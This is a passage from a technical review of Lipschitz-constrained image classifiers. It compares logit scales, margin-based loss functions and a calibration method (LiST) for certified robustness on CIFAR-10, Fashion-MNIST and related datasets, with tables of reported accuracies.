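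Shorter training might also explain an odd result at s = 8, where certified accuracy at 108/255 rises from 2.0% to 9.2% as the training set shrinks from 50,000 images to 1,000. Another possible cause is that a small subset contains fewer pairs of nearby images with different labels, which leaves room for wider margins.

### Accuracy-robustness curves for three losses

In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Béthune and colleagues trained smaller networks, with 0.4 million parameters, using three losses. For cross-entropy, they varied s. For the hinge loss, which penalises margins below a chosen size, they varied that size. Hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) adds a term to the hinge loss that rewards a high average margin, and they varied the balance between the two terms.

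Plotting clean accuracy against certified accuracy at the usual radius gave a curve for each loss. Along each curve, higher clean accuracy comes with lower certified accuracy. Using other measures of robustness changed the shape of the curves, but the trade-off remained. Béthune and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves when judging two architectures or training methods, because a single run of each could land at quite different points on the trade-off.

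With well-chosen loss parameters, one of these small networks reached a clean accuracy of 88.2% without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. This is 25 points above the best result in the first table, even though the network had only a quarter as many parameters, so a lack of parameters cannot explain the lower figure. The comparison does not isolate the effect of s, because the training recipe was also quite different. It included random crops, flips and colour changes, and the learning rates were 100 to 5,000 times as high.

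The scales are not directly comparable either, because this experiment used pixel values from 0 to 256. The 88.2% result is good evidence that a small 1-Lipschitz network can classify CIFAR-10 fairly accurately, but we can't infer from it how much accuracy the first network would have gained from a higher scale alone.

### Changing the scale during training

If the loss determines which function a network learns, the scale at the end of training should matter more than the scale at the start. Béthune and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture for 200 epochs at a fixed scale between 0.25 and 8. They then gradually doubled or halved the scale over another 200 epochs, while tracking validation accuracy and mean certifiable robustness, which is the average margin when there are several classes.

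After a few epochs the networks reached a common trade-off curve. They moved along it as s changed, and where they ended depended on the final value of s. Béthune and colleagues suggest that a single run with a changing s could replace a compute-intensive search over many fixed values.

One network started at s = 1 and another at s = 4, and both finished at s = 2. Their validation accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they gave the same answer on 93.5% of the validation images. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on at most 65%. But networks trained on the same images tend to share mistakes, so we would need to measure the agreement between networks with different final scales to know how much of the agreement here is due to s.

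These two runs are also direct evidence of underfitting. Their training accuracies were 78.4% and 77.9%, less than a point above their validation accuracies, so each network misclassified more than a fifth of its training images. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for underfitting in the network that started at s = 4. Networks move along the curve as s changes, so this one was probably more accurate before its scale was lowered. If so, it could represent a better classifier than its final one, and training at the lower scale moved it away from that classifier.

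When Béthune and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of filters in the convolutional layers, the wider networks had both higher accuracy and larger average margins. Changing s only moves a network along its trade-off curve, whereas widening the network improves the curve itself. A small network's low accuracy at a single scale can therefore result from both the loss and the network's size.

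### Slow optimisation or underfitting

Some of the Fashion-MNIST networks with high scales, such as the one that went from 8 to 16, needed more epochs to converge than the others. The first CIFAR-10 experiment used the same 300 epochs and very low learning rate for every scale, so longer training might improve its results at s = 4 and s = 8. Overfitting could also have lowered these results, since the training images were not augmented.

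Although the learning rate was fixed, the steps were probably of similar size at all six scales, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This cancels most of the effect of multiplying the loss by a constant. With plain gradient descent, a larger s would mean larger steps, so a fixed learning rate could make the comparison unfair.

The difference in convergence speed more likely comes from how the loss weights examples, since at large s the network learns late in training mainly from the examples it still gets wrong. Béthune and colleagues report no similar lag at low scales. Slow optimisation is therefore a more plausible problem for the top rows of the first table than for the bottom ones, and the low accuracy at s = 0.25 more likely comes from the loss itself.

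The choice of optimiser can also affect such comparisons. Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimiser and the method of limiting the weights. For each method, they kept the run with the lowest validation loss in each range of Lipschitz bounds. Muon, an optimiser that controls the spectral norm of its updates, gave lower losses at lower bounds than AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

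These are upper bounds on L, so Muon's advantage may come partly from tighter bounds rather than better functions. The comparison also uses validation loss, which depends on both fitting and generalisation. Even so, a poor result from one optimiser at one Lipschitz bound is weak evidence that the bound rules out a better result.

### Later sweeps on larger networks

Chiron and colleagues ran a similar sweep on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, a Lipschitz-constrained version of the standard 18-layer image network ResNet-18. They trained it for much longer, about 2,200 epochs, and varied L instead of s, which is equivalent. The figures below are percentages averaged over three runs. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a radius of 0.5.

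| L (equivalent to s) | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

As before, clean accuracy rises with the scale throughout, while certified accuracy rises and then falls. The network at L = 1 is again worse on both measures than one at a moderately higher L. Chiron and colleagues tabulate only five of the eight values they tried, so certified accuracy could instead peak at L = 2 or L = 8. The differences in clean accuracy are far larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 points.

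At L = 1, clean accuracy was still 63.1% after more than seven times as many epochs, so slow optimisation is unlikely to explain most of the poor results at small scales. The network was 12 points more accurate than Béthune and colleagues' network at s = 1, and 16 points more accurate at a scale of 4. Architecture and training recipe therefore affect accuracy at a given scale, and the default s = 1 accounts for only part of the low accuracy in the first table.

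The certificates also become looser as the scale rises. At L = 128, they cover fewer than 1% of the images at 36/255, but about a third of the images withstand AutoAttack at more than three times that distance.

A high scale does not fully close the gap to unconstrained networks. An ordinary ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 93.0% in the same study, 4.4 points above the network at L = 128. Raising L from 32 to 128 added only 1.8 points, so a further increase might not close the gap. The two networks also differ in other ways. For example, the ordinary one uses batch normalisation, which centres and rescales the activations, while the constrained one only centres them.

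Losses that do not fix L at 1 can have the same problem with small scales. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* that too low a Lipschitz constant makes the classifier overly smooth and reduces both clean and certified accuracy. They illustrate this with GloRo, an existing margin loss, on two interlocking crescents of points. As they demanded wider margins, training with GloRo produced lower Lipschitz constants and eventually an almost straight boundary, which cannot separate the crescents.

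Their own loss sets the scale from the required margin. For a single score divided by its Lipschitz constant, the scale is s = ln((1 − p)/p)/ε, where ε is the required radius and p sets how lightly the loss penalises violations. In one of their examples, ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, so s ≈ 46. On the crescents, this loss gave a classifier that was correct and robust on every point at the true margin. The loss also subtracts an offset from the score and limits L in a different way, so the scale may not fully explain this result.

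*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest images in these comparisons. It trains constrained and unconstrained versions of one architecture for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The constrained version, with a high s chosen to make it as accurate as possible, labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, against 94.4% for the unconstrained version.

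The gap was much wider on mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The constrained network scored 51.8 and the unconstrained one 64.6. The accurate constrained network was also not robust enough to give useful certificates, so Massena and colleagues certified a network trained at s = 20 instead. They guaranteed that network a pixel accuracy of 81.8% against any perturbation of the whole image up to a length of 0.1.

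## Loss functions designed for bounded margins

Changing the logit scale s changes the influence of every training example at once. Researchers have also designed losses that penalize margins below a minimum, keep decreasing as the margin grows past it, or gradually flatten. Papers often introduce such a loss together with a new layer or architecture, so their main results are weak evidence about the effect of the loss alone.

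The losses are easiest to compare when there are only two classes, because each loss then depends only on the margin M. The pull on an example is the rate at which its loss falls as M rises. For plain cross-entropy at s = 1, the pull is 1/(1 + exp(M)).

### Eight losses and their parameters

In the table, m is the required margin, normally √2·L·ε for a target radius ε.

| Loss | Formula for two classes | Parameters | Pull on a certified example |
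|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, m − M) | m | None |
| HKR | −M + α·max(0, m − M) | m, α | Constant at 1 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | log(1 + exp(−(M − √2·c·L))) | c, the target radius | At most 0.5, fading |
| Offset cross-entropy | T·log(1 + exp(−(M − u)/T)) | u, T | Near 1 until M approaches u, if T is small |
| GloRo | log(1 + (1 + exp(m))·exp(−M)) if M > 0 | ε | Fading |
| EMMA | log(1 + exp(−(M − u))), with u set for each image and class | ε | Fading |
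| Certificate regularisation | log(1 + exp(−M)) − γ·max(M, 0) | γ | Never below γ |
| Logit annealing | −T·(1 − p)^β·log p, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−(M − ξ)/T)) | T, ξ, β | Fading faster than without β |

The hinge loss corresponds most directly to certified accuracy. Its gradient with respect to an example's margin has constant magnitude below the required margin m and is zero above it. If m is so large that no example reaches it, this gradient is the same for every example. With balanced classes, the hinge loss then becomes the Wasserstein objective, which can produce a poor classifier.

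Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues proposed HKR in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) so that examples beyond the margin would still contribute to the loss. Its first term is the Wasserstein objective, and α sets the extra weight of examples below the margin. The combined loss still describes an optimal transport problem, but it can give some examples more than their usual weight, favouring the closest pairs with different labels, which are the hardest to classify.

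Serrurier and colleagues also state that, if the classes are more than 2m apart, the function that minimizes the HKR loss gives every example at least the required score. Their proposition allows any α ≥ 0, but it cannot hold for very small α. At α = 0 the loss is the Wasserstein objective, and minimizing it misclassified 18 of the 40 points on a line in the earlier example. For those points, with m just below 0.5, the result holds for any α above 1.

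For several classes, HKR trains one score per class to separate that class from all the others. Serrurier and colleagues normalise each output separately, so each score is 1-Lipschitz but the whole vector may not be. Their certified radius is therefore half the margin.

Tsuzuku and colleagues instead modified cross-entropy. Their Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·c·L to every wrong class's logit, which is equivalent to subtracting the same offset from the true class's logit. The true class then has the largest logit in the loss only if its original logit exceeds every other by more than this offset. Their method does not fix L, so the network can also reduce the offset by becoming flatter. They note that if c is extremely large, a constant function becomes optimal.

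*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) adds a temperature T to this loss. It uses T = 1/4 and an offset of u = √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1. Multiplying the loss by T keeps the gradient with respect to each logit below 1 in magnitude at every temperature.

GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an extra class that means "not certified". As Brau and colleagues describe it, the extra class's logit is the runner-up's logit plus √2·L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the target radius, and training applies cross-entropy to the enlarged set of classes. The top logit exceeds the extra class's logit exactly when the prediction is certified at radius ε. The method computes L during training, so gradient updates also take L into account.

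EMMA, proposed by Hu, Zou and colleagues in 2023, replaces the single offset with one that depends on the current image and the class most likely to be predicted instead of the true one. This focuses training on increasing the margin between those two classes.

Certificate regularisation, from Singla and colleagues in 2022, adds a reward of γ per unit of positive margin to cross-entropy. Lai, Huang and colleagues proposed logit annealing as a replacement in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). It takes the offset loss with temperature T and multiplies it by (1 − p)^β, where p is the true class's probability. This factor, borrowed from the focal loss, shrinks the loss as p approaches 1. They usually set T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5.

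### The pull on three training points

Suppose a network with L = 1 has margins of −0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 on three training points. With a target radius of 36/255, the required margin is just under 0.2. The first point is misclassified, the second is barely certified at the target radius, and the third has a certified radius of 0.71, about five times the target. HKR uses a single score in the two-class case, so its row uses the three margins as scores.

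| Loss and settings | M = −0.1 | M = 0.2 | M = 1.0 | Share of the pull on the misclassified point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, s = 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 42% |
| Hinge, m ≈ 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| HKR, m ≈ 0.2, α = 50 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 96% |
| Lipschitz-margin training, c = 36/255 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 41% |
| Offset cross-entropy, u = √2, T = 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 35% |
| Offset cross-entropy, u = √2/16, T = 1/64 | 1.00 | 0.0008 | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 99.9% |
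| GloRo, ε = 36/255 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 23% |
| Certificate regularisation, γ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 23% |
| Logit annealing, usual settings | 1.31 | 1.26 | 0.75 | 39% |

The numbers are most meaningful when compared within a row, because the learning rate or optimiser can compensate for a loss's overall size. EMMA has no row because its offsets change with the image. If the offsets lie between zero and the required margin, EMMA's pull on each point lies between those of plain cross-entropy and Lipschitz-margin training.

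A loss function's settings can matter more than its formula. With Prach and Lampert's usual parameters, offset cross-entropy treats the three points almost equally, much like the Wasserstein objective. With the smaller offset and temperature, it behaves almost like the hinge loss.

GloRo and certificate regularisation both pull less on the misclassified point than on either certified one. In GloRo, the true class is the runner-up on a misclassified point, so raising its logit also raises the logit of the extra class, which partly cancels the effect. GloRo networks can have a larger L. With L = 10 and the same certified radii, the pull on the third point almost vanishes, but the misclassified point still gets less than half the pull of the barely certified one.

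Without annealing (β = 0), and with T and ξ unchanged, the pulls are 0.94, 0.92 and 0.79, so the third point gets 84% as much pull as the first. With β = 5, it gets 57%. Annealing therefore shifts pull away from points with large margins, but far less sharply than the hinge loss does. With many classes, p is often smaller and the annealing is weaker.

### Objections to certificate regularisation

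Lai and colleagues raise three objections to certificate regularisation. The first is that its gradient is discontinuous. With two classes and γ = 0.5, the gradient's magnitude jumps from 0.5 to 1.0 as an example crosses the decision boundary. They plot the loss as the weights vary and find abrupt transitions, which they expect to make training unstable.

The hinge loss also has a jump in its gradient, but the direction of the jump in certificate regularisation is a more serious problem. The hinge loss's gradient drops to zero once the margin is large enough, whereas certificate regularisation's gradient gets larger once an example is classified correctly. Misclassifying one example can therefore lower the total loss. Suppose two images have margins that add up to 0.2. With γ = 0.5, their total loss is 1.189 if both margins are 0.1, but only 1.149 if one is 0.3 and the other is −0.1. Plain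 cross-entropy is lower for the equal split, which classifies both images correctly.

The second objection is gradient domination. Lai and colleagues plot the gradient against the probability p of the true class and find that it grows without limit as p approaches 1. They argue that confident examples then hinder learning from other examples in the same batch.

The unlimited growth comes from measuring the gradient with respect to p. For two classes, the derivative of the regularisation term with respect to p is −γ/(p(1 − p)), which diverges. But p changes by only p(1 − p) per unit of margin, so the two factors cancel and the derivative with respect to the margin is always −γ. The gradient that reaches the network's weights therefore does not grow without limit. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the extra pull never fades. In the three-point example, the point with a margin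 of 1.0 gets about one and a half times the pull of the misclassified point.

Their third objection is that the regularisation tends to lower clean accuracy in exchange for larger margins. The example with two images shows how this could happen, but their benchmark results give the objection little support. Adding the regularisation to cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and raised it by 0.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs.

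### Experiments that change only the loss

Prach and Lampert trained AOL-Small, the smallest of their networks with almost-orthogonal layers, on CIFAR-10 with different versions of the loss, changing the offset and temperature together. The results are in per cent.

| Offset u | T | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
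| √2/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| √2 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4√2 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16√2 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

Since u/T is the same in every row, this sweep is equivalent to varying the logit scale s = 1/T with a fixed offset on the scaled logits. The pattern matches the earlier sweeps. In the paper's main results, the same network with u = √2 and T = 1/4 has a clean accuracy of 69.8% instead of 70.4%, so differences of about half a point between losses may be noise.

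Serrurier and colleagues compared losses on the binary task of detecting eyeglasses in 128×128 face photographs from the CelebA dataset. The three networks below had the same architecture and method of preserving gradient norms. The attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini–Wagner (CW), which searches for small perturbations that change the prediction. The figures are accuracies in per cent, not certified accuracies.

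| Loss | Clean | PGD, radius 2 | PGD, radius 5 | CW, radius 2 | CW, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.5 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | 97.2 | 88.7 | 34.9 | 80.8 | 29.5 |
| HKR, m = 1, α = 50 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 69.8 | 88.6 | 56.4 |

The hinge network was the most accurate on clean images but much less accurate than the HKR network at radius 5. This fits the formulas, because the hinge loss doesn't reward raising a score beyond 1, while HKR does. HKR also beat cross-entropy in every column, but the comparison tests only one setting per loss, so another logit scale might have brought cross-entropy closer. The attacks covered only 500 test images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of around two points, far less than the gap at radius 5.

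Lai and colleagues ran the broadest set of comparisons. Their small LipConvNet has ten convolutional layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They also tested two larger designs, LiResNet (a residual network from earlier work) and their own BRONet. The values in the table are again percentages.

| Network and dataset | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvNet, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 29.2 |
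| | Logit annealing | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 32.6 |
| LipConvNet, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| | Certificate regularisation | 48.4 | 34.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 |
| | Logit annealing | 48.6 | 35.4 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| LipConvNet, Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0 | 26.3 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| | Certificate regularisation | 38.5 | 27.1 | 17.8 | 11.7 |
| | Logit annealing | 39.4 | 28.1 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
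| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | Without logit annealing | 80.5 | 68.9 | 56.3 | 42.7 |
| | With logit annealing | 81.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 | 40.7 |
| LiResNet, ImageNet | Without logit annealing | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| | With logit annealing | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |

The BRONet and LiResNet runs with logit annealing also use EMMA's offsets, so these rows show the effect of combined losses. The baselines probably use EMMA with ordinary cross-entropy.

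Logit annealing gives small but consistent gains over certificate regularisation. Lai and colleagues compared the two losses in 16 pairs of LipConvNets, with three kinds of layer, three widths and two datasets. At 36/255, logit annealing was never worse and was better by 0.6 points on average. The pairs share test images, so they are not 16 independent tests, but random variation between training runs would be unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

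The evidence that the annealing itself causes the improvement is weaker. On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues varied β from 1 to 7 in a LipConvNet. Clean accuracy rose from 48.6% to 49.0%, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%, and certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 17.2% to 16.1%. We can't tell how much the annealing adds without a run at β = 0, which would leave only the offset and temperature.

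They also chose T, ξ and β by testing a range of values on this network and dataset. Because of an implementation oversight, later LipConvNet experiments used ξ = 2√2 instead of the chosen value of 2. The loss still improved on the baselines, so its benefit does not seem to depend on a finely tuned offset.

### Better losses or a different trade-off

A new loss can raise certified accuracy just by moving the network along the same accuracy-robustness curve. The CIFAR-10 results are hard to distinguish from such a move. In the LipConvNet, logit annealing lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 3.4 points, a gain of nearly 6 points for each point lost. In Prach and Lampert's sweep, the first reduction in scale gained about 12 points per point lost and the second gained about 2, so the ratio for logit annealing lies between them.

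The second row of that sweep is an even closer comparison. Offset cross-entropy without annealing reached 77.4% clean accuracy and 63.0%, 47.6% and 33.0% at the three usual radii, all within half a point of the LipConvNet with logit annealing. The networks and training recipes differ, so this does not prove that the losses are equivalent, but it shows that the annealing factor is not necessary for such results.

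On BRONet-M, the same loss had the opposite effect. Clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255 each rose by less than a point, while certified accuracy at 108/255 fell by 2 points. This also looks like a change in trade-off.

The gains on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet are better evidence for the loss, because clean accuracy and certified accuracy at all three radii rose together. A larger logit scale could also raise all four if the baseline's scale were much too small, as in the bottom two rows of Prach and Lampert's sweep, but this is an unlikely explanation. When a network is trained at too small a scale, most of its correct predictions remain certified even at 108/255. In the bottom row of the sweep, 82% of correct predictions were certified at that radius, compared with only 27% for the cross-entropy baseline on Tiny-ImageNet, though the datasets differ.

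These improvements are around one or two points, and changes in architecture and data have had larger effects. Hu and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy for a GloRo-trained residual network on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 70.0% to 78.1% by adding orthogonal dense layers and better generated training images. Clean accuracy also rose by 4.9 points, so the gain cannot be explained by trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

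Béthune and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves, but Lai and colleagues mostly use one setting per loss. Their comparisons therefore show an improvement over particular baselines, but not over everything cross-entropy can achieve.

### Is there a fixed margin budget?

Brau and colleagues describe these losses as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget". This is almost literally true for two examples with different labels, because the distance between them limits the sum of their scores in favour of the true labels.

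For a whole training set with balanced classes, the Wasserstein distance likewise sets an upper limit on the average score. A network may not reach that limit, and the loss affects how close it gets. On the 40 points, the accurate signed distance had a total margin nearly two-thirds smaller than the Wasserstein optimum's, and also distributed it differently among the points.

An image far from every image with a different label can have a large margin without reducing the margins of other images, whereas two nearby images with different labels limit each other's margins. A better architecture can also raise the total margin, as the wider networks did on Fashion-MNIST.

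Measured radii give the allocation view some support. Lai and colleagues compared certified radii on CIFAR-100 after training with three losses.

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| Certificate regularisation | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

Certificate regularisation increased the spread and produced a longer tail of large radii, as its constant reward would suggest. Logit annealing gave the highest median and the least skewed distribution, consistent with a loss that shifts emphasis from large margins to moderate ones. No training margin exceeded 2.0, even when a larger γ strengthened the regularisation reward. The paper attributes this ceiling to limited model capacity, although the distances between differently labelled images also limit the margins.

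## Calibration as a way to choose the Lipschitz constant

Most of the losses above require choosing settings that move a network along the accuracy-robustness curve. Chiron and colleagues propose choosing the Lipschitz constant L so that the network's probabilities match how often it is right. Their method, LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training), adjusts L during training until the probabilities no longer need a temperature correction.

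### Measuring and correcting confidence

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is its largest softmax probability. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin Bₘ:

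ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Suppose 600 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.85, and 400 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.65. Both gaps are 0.05, so the ECE is 5%. A signed version keeps the direction of each gap and equals overall mean confidence minus overall accuracy, here +1%, where a positive value means overconfidence.

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training by dividing the logits by a temperature T. This lowers confidence if T is above 1 and raises it if T is below 1, without changing any predicted class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, kept the weights fixed and chose the T that minimised cross-entropy on held-out data. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

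### Why a tight bound lowers confidence

Once an unconstrained network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep reducing the training loss by becoming more confident. It makes more mistakes on new images than on training images, so its confidence on new images is too high. Guo and colleagues observed this late in training on CIFAR-100, where test error fell from 29% to 27% while test cross-entropy got worse.

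A 1-Lipschitz network may be unable to raise its confidence in this way. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a two-class predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs can lower its expected loss. Multiplying the logits by a constant is one such function. An unconstrained network can scale up its logits by enlarging its weights, but a network already at its Lipschitz bound cannot. In the earlier ten-class example with D = 1 and s = 1, the best possible network gave the correct class a probability of only 18%.

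Chiron and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10 show the change from underconfidence to overconfidence. The mean confidences below are calculated from their accuracies and signed errors.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 40.1 | −23.0 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 64.7 | −13.5 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 82.3 | −3.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 88.2 | +1.5 |
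| L = 128 | 88.6 | 94.1 | +5.5 |
| Unconstrained | 93.0 | 97.7 | +4.7 |

At L = 1, part of the high loss comes from low confidence, which temperature scaling can correct. Temperature scaling cannot improve the low clean accuracy, because rescaling the logits does not change the predicted classes.

Some unconstrained networks are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that several newer image models were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%. Calibration also depends on the training method. Label smoothing, which trains on softened labels, left Chiron and colleagues' unconstrained network underconfident by 4.8 points. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports that adversarial training, which uses perturbed images, tends to reduce overconfidence. In Chiron and colleagues' experiment,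 however, the adversarially trained network was overconfident by 7.6 points, more than the ordinary one.

### Rescaling a network or retraining it

Temperature scaling leaves the certified radius unchanged, because it divides the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same T. But training with a different L produces a different function. Chiron and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the logits of their trained 1-Lipschitz network by about 1.85 calibrated it best. Among networks trained with different constants, the best calibrated had L ≈ 32.

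They attribute the mismatch mainly to differences in accuracy. The 1-Lipschitz network is right 63% of the time, so its mean confidence only has to rise from 40% to 63%. The network trained at L = 32 is much more accurate and needs a mean confidence of about 87%. Retraining at L = 1.85 would therefore probably not give a calibrated network. The networks trained at L = 1 and L = 4 were underconfident by 23 and 13 points, so one trained at L = 1.85 would probably fall in between.

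### How LiST searches for L

Because each change in L alters what the network learns, LiST repeats the correction throughout training:

1. Set aside 10% of the training images as a calibration set and start with L = 1.
2. Train for one epoch on the other 90%.
3. Find the temperature T that minimises cross-entropy on the calibration set.
4. Divide L by T, spreading the change evenly over the layers.
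5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until L varies by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs.
6. Freeze L and train for another 100 epochs on all the images, including the calibration set.

For example, if T is 0.5 when L is 1, L doubles to 2. An untrained network has low confidence, so L rises quickly at first, then falls as the network learns and becomes overconfident. On CIFAR-10, the search took about 2,200 epochs and ended at L ≈ 34.7. Four runs with starting values from 0.01 to 10 ended within 3% of one another.

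Stopping as soon as T is close to 1 would be unreliable because small corrections accumulate. If T stayed at 0.99 for 30 epochs, L would grow by 35%.

Chiron and colleagues justify the last step with a bound on the generalisation gap that is proportional to L/√N for N training images. With L frozen, returning the held-out 10% to the training set makes the bound about 5% smaller. They conclude that this step cannot harm generalisation, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The step raised clean accuracy by 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and, in single runs, by 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, but these gains are too small to rule out chance.

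### When a calibrated L exists

Chiron and colleagues prove that some L requires no temperature correction, under four assumptions about the networks that training produces:

- The logits remain bounded over any limited range of L and change continuously with L.
- At every L, the calibration set contains a misclassified image and an image with unequal logits, and the true class's logit is above the mean logit on average.
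- At some small L, the best temperature is below 1.
- At some larger L, the best temperature is above 1.

In the proof, the calibration loss is a function of 1/T. It is strictly convex because its second derivative is the average variance of the logits under the predicted probabilities. The loss first falls as 1/T rises from zero, since the true class's logit is above average, and eventually grows without limit because of the misclassified image. Each L therefore has exactly one best temperature, which changes continuously with L. This temperature is below 1 at one value of L and above 1 at another, so it equals 1 somewhere in between.

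The continuity assumption is the hardest to justify. A small change in L could lead training to a quite different solution, so the best temperature could jump past 1. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the agreement between their four starting values as evidence that training behaves smoothly. They do not prove that the calibrated L is unique. The last assumption relies on overconfidence at large L. They observed this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but Hekler and colleagues' results suggest it may not hold for every training method.

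A best temperature of 1 is also a weaker condition than calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input x and two equally common classes, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Logistic regression fits its own scale, so its best temperature is 1. At x = 1 it gives the second class a probability of about 81%. The true probability is 50% just below that point and 100% just above it, so no single temperature can correct both errors.

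### Results on three datasets

The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages averaged over three runs. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, cross-entropy | 93.0 | – | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Unconstrained, focal loss | 93.1 | – | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Unconstrained, adversarial training | 87.0 | – | 61.9 | 7.7 |
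| Fixed L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 13.5 |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 | 1.6 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 1.2 |

LiST had the lowest calibration error, with an ECE of 0.8%. This is about as low as the test can measure, because with 10,000 images and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still have an ECE of roughly 0.5% to 1% by chance.

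However, Chiron and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the baselines, because they wanted to compare calibration without correction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends also evaluating models after temperature scaling, since differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, scaling reduced the ECE of five ordinary networks from 3.0–4.6% to 0.3–0.9%. Scaling would probably bring many of the baselines close to LiST, and the fixed-L networks would keep their certified accuracy. The results therefore show that LiST networks need little correction, but not that they are better calibrated than corrected baselines.

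LiST's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. A separate table in the same paper lists it as 25.8% at L ≈ 34.7, almost 9 points below the figure above. The gap is about five times the reported standard deviation. The same table lists an ECE of 1.3%.

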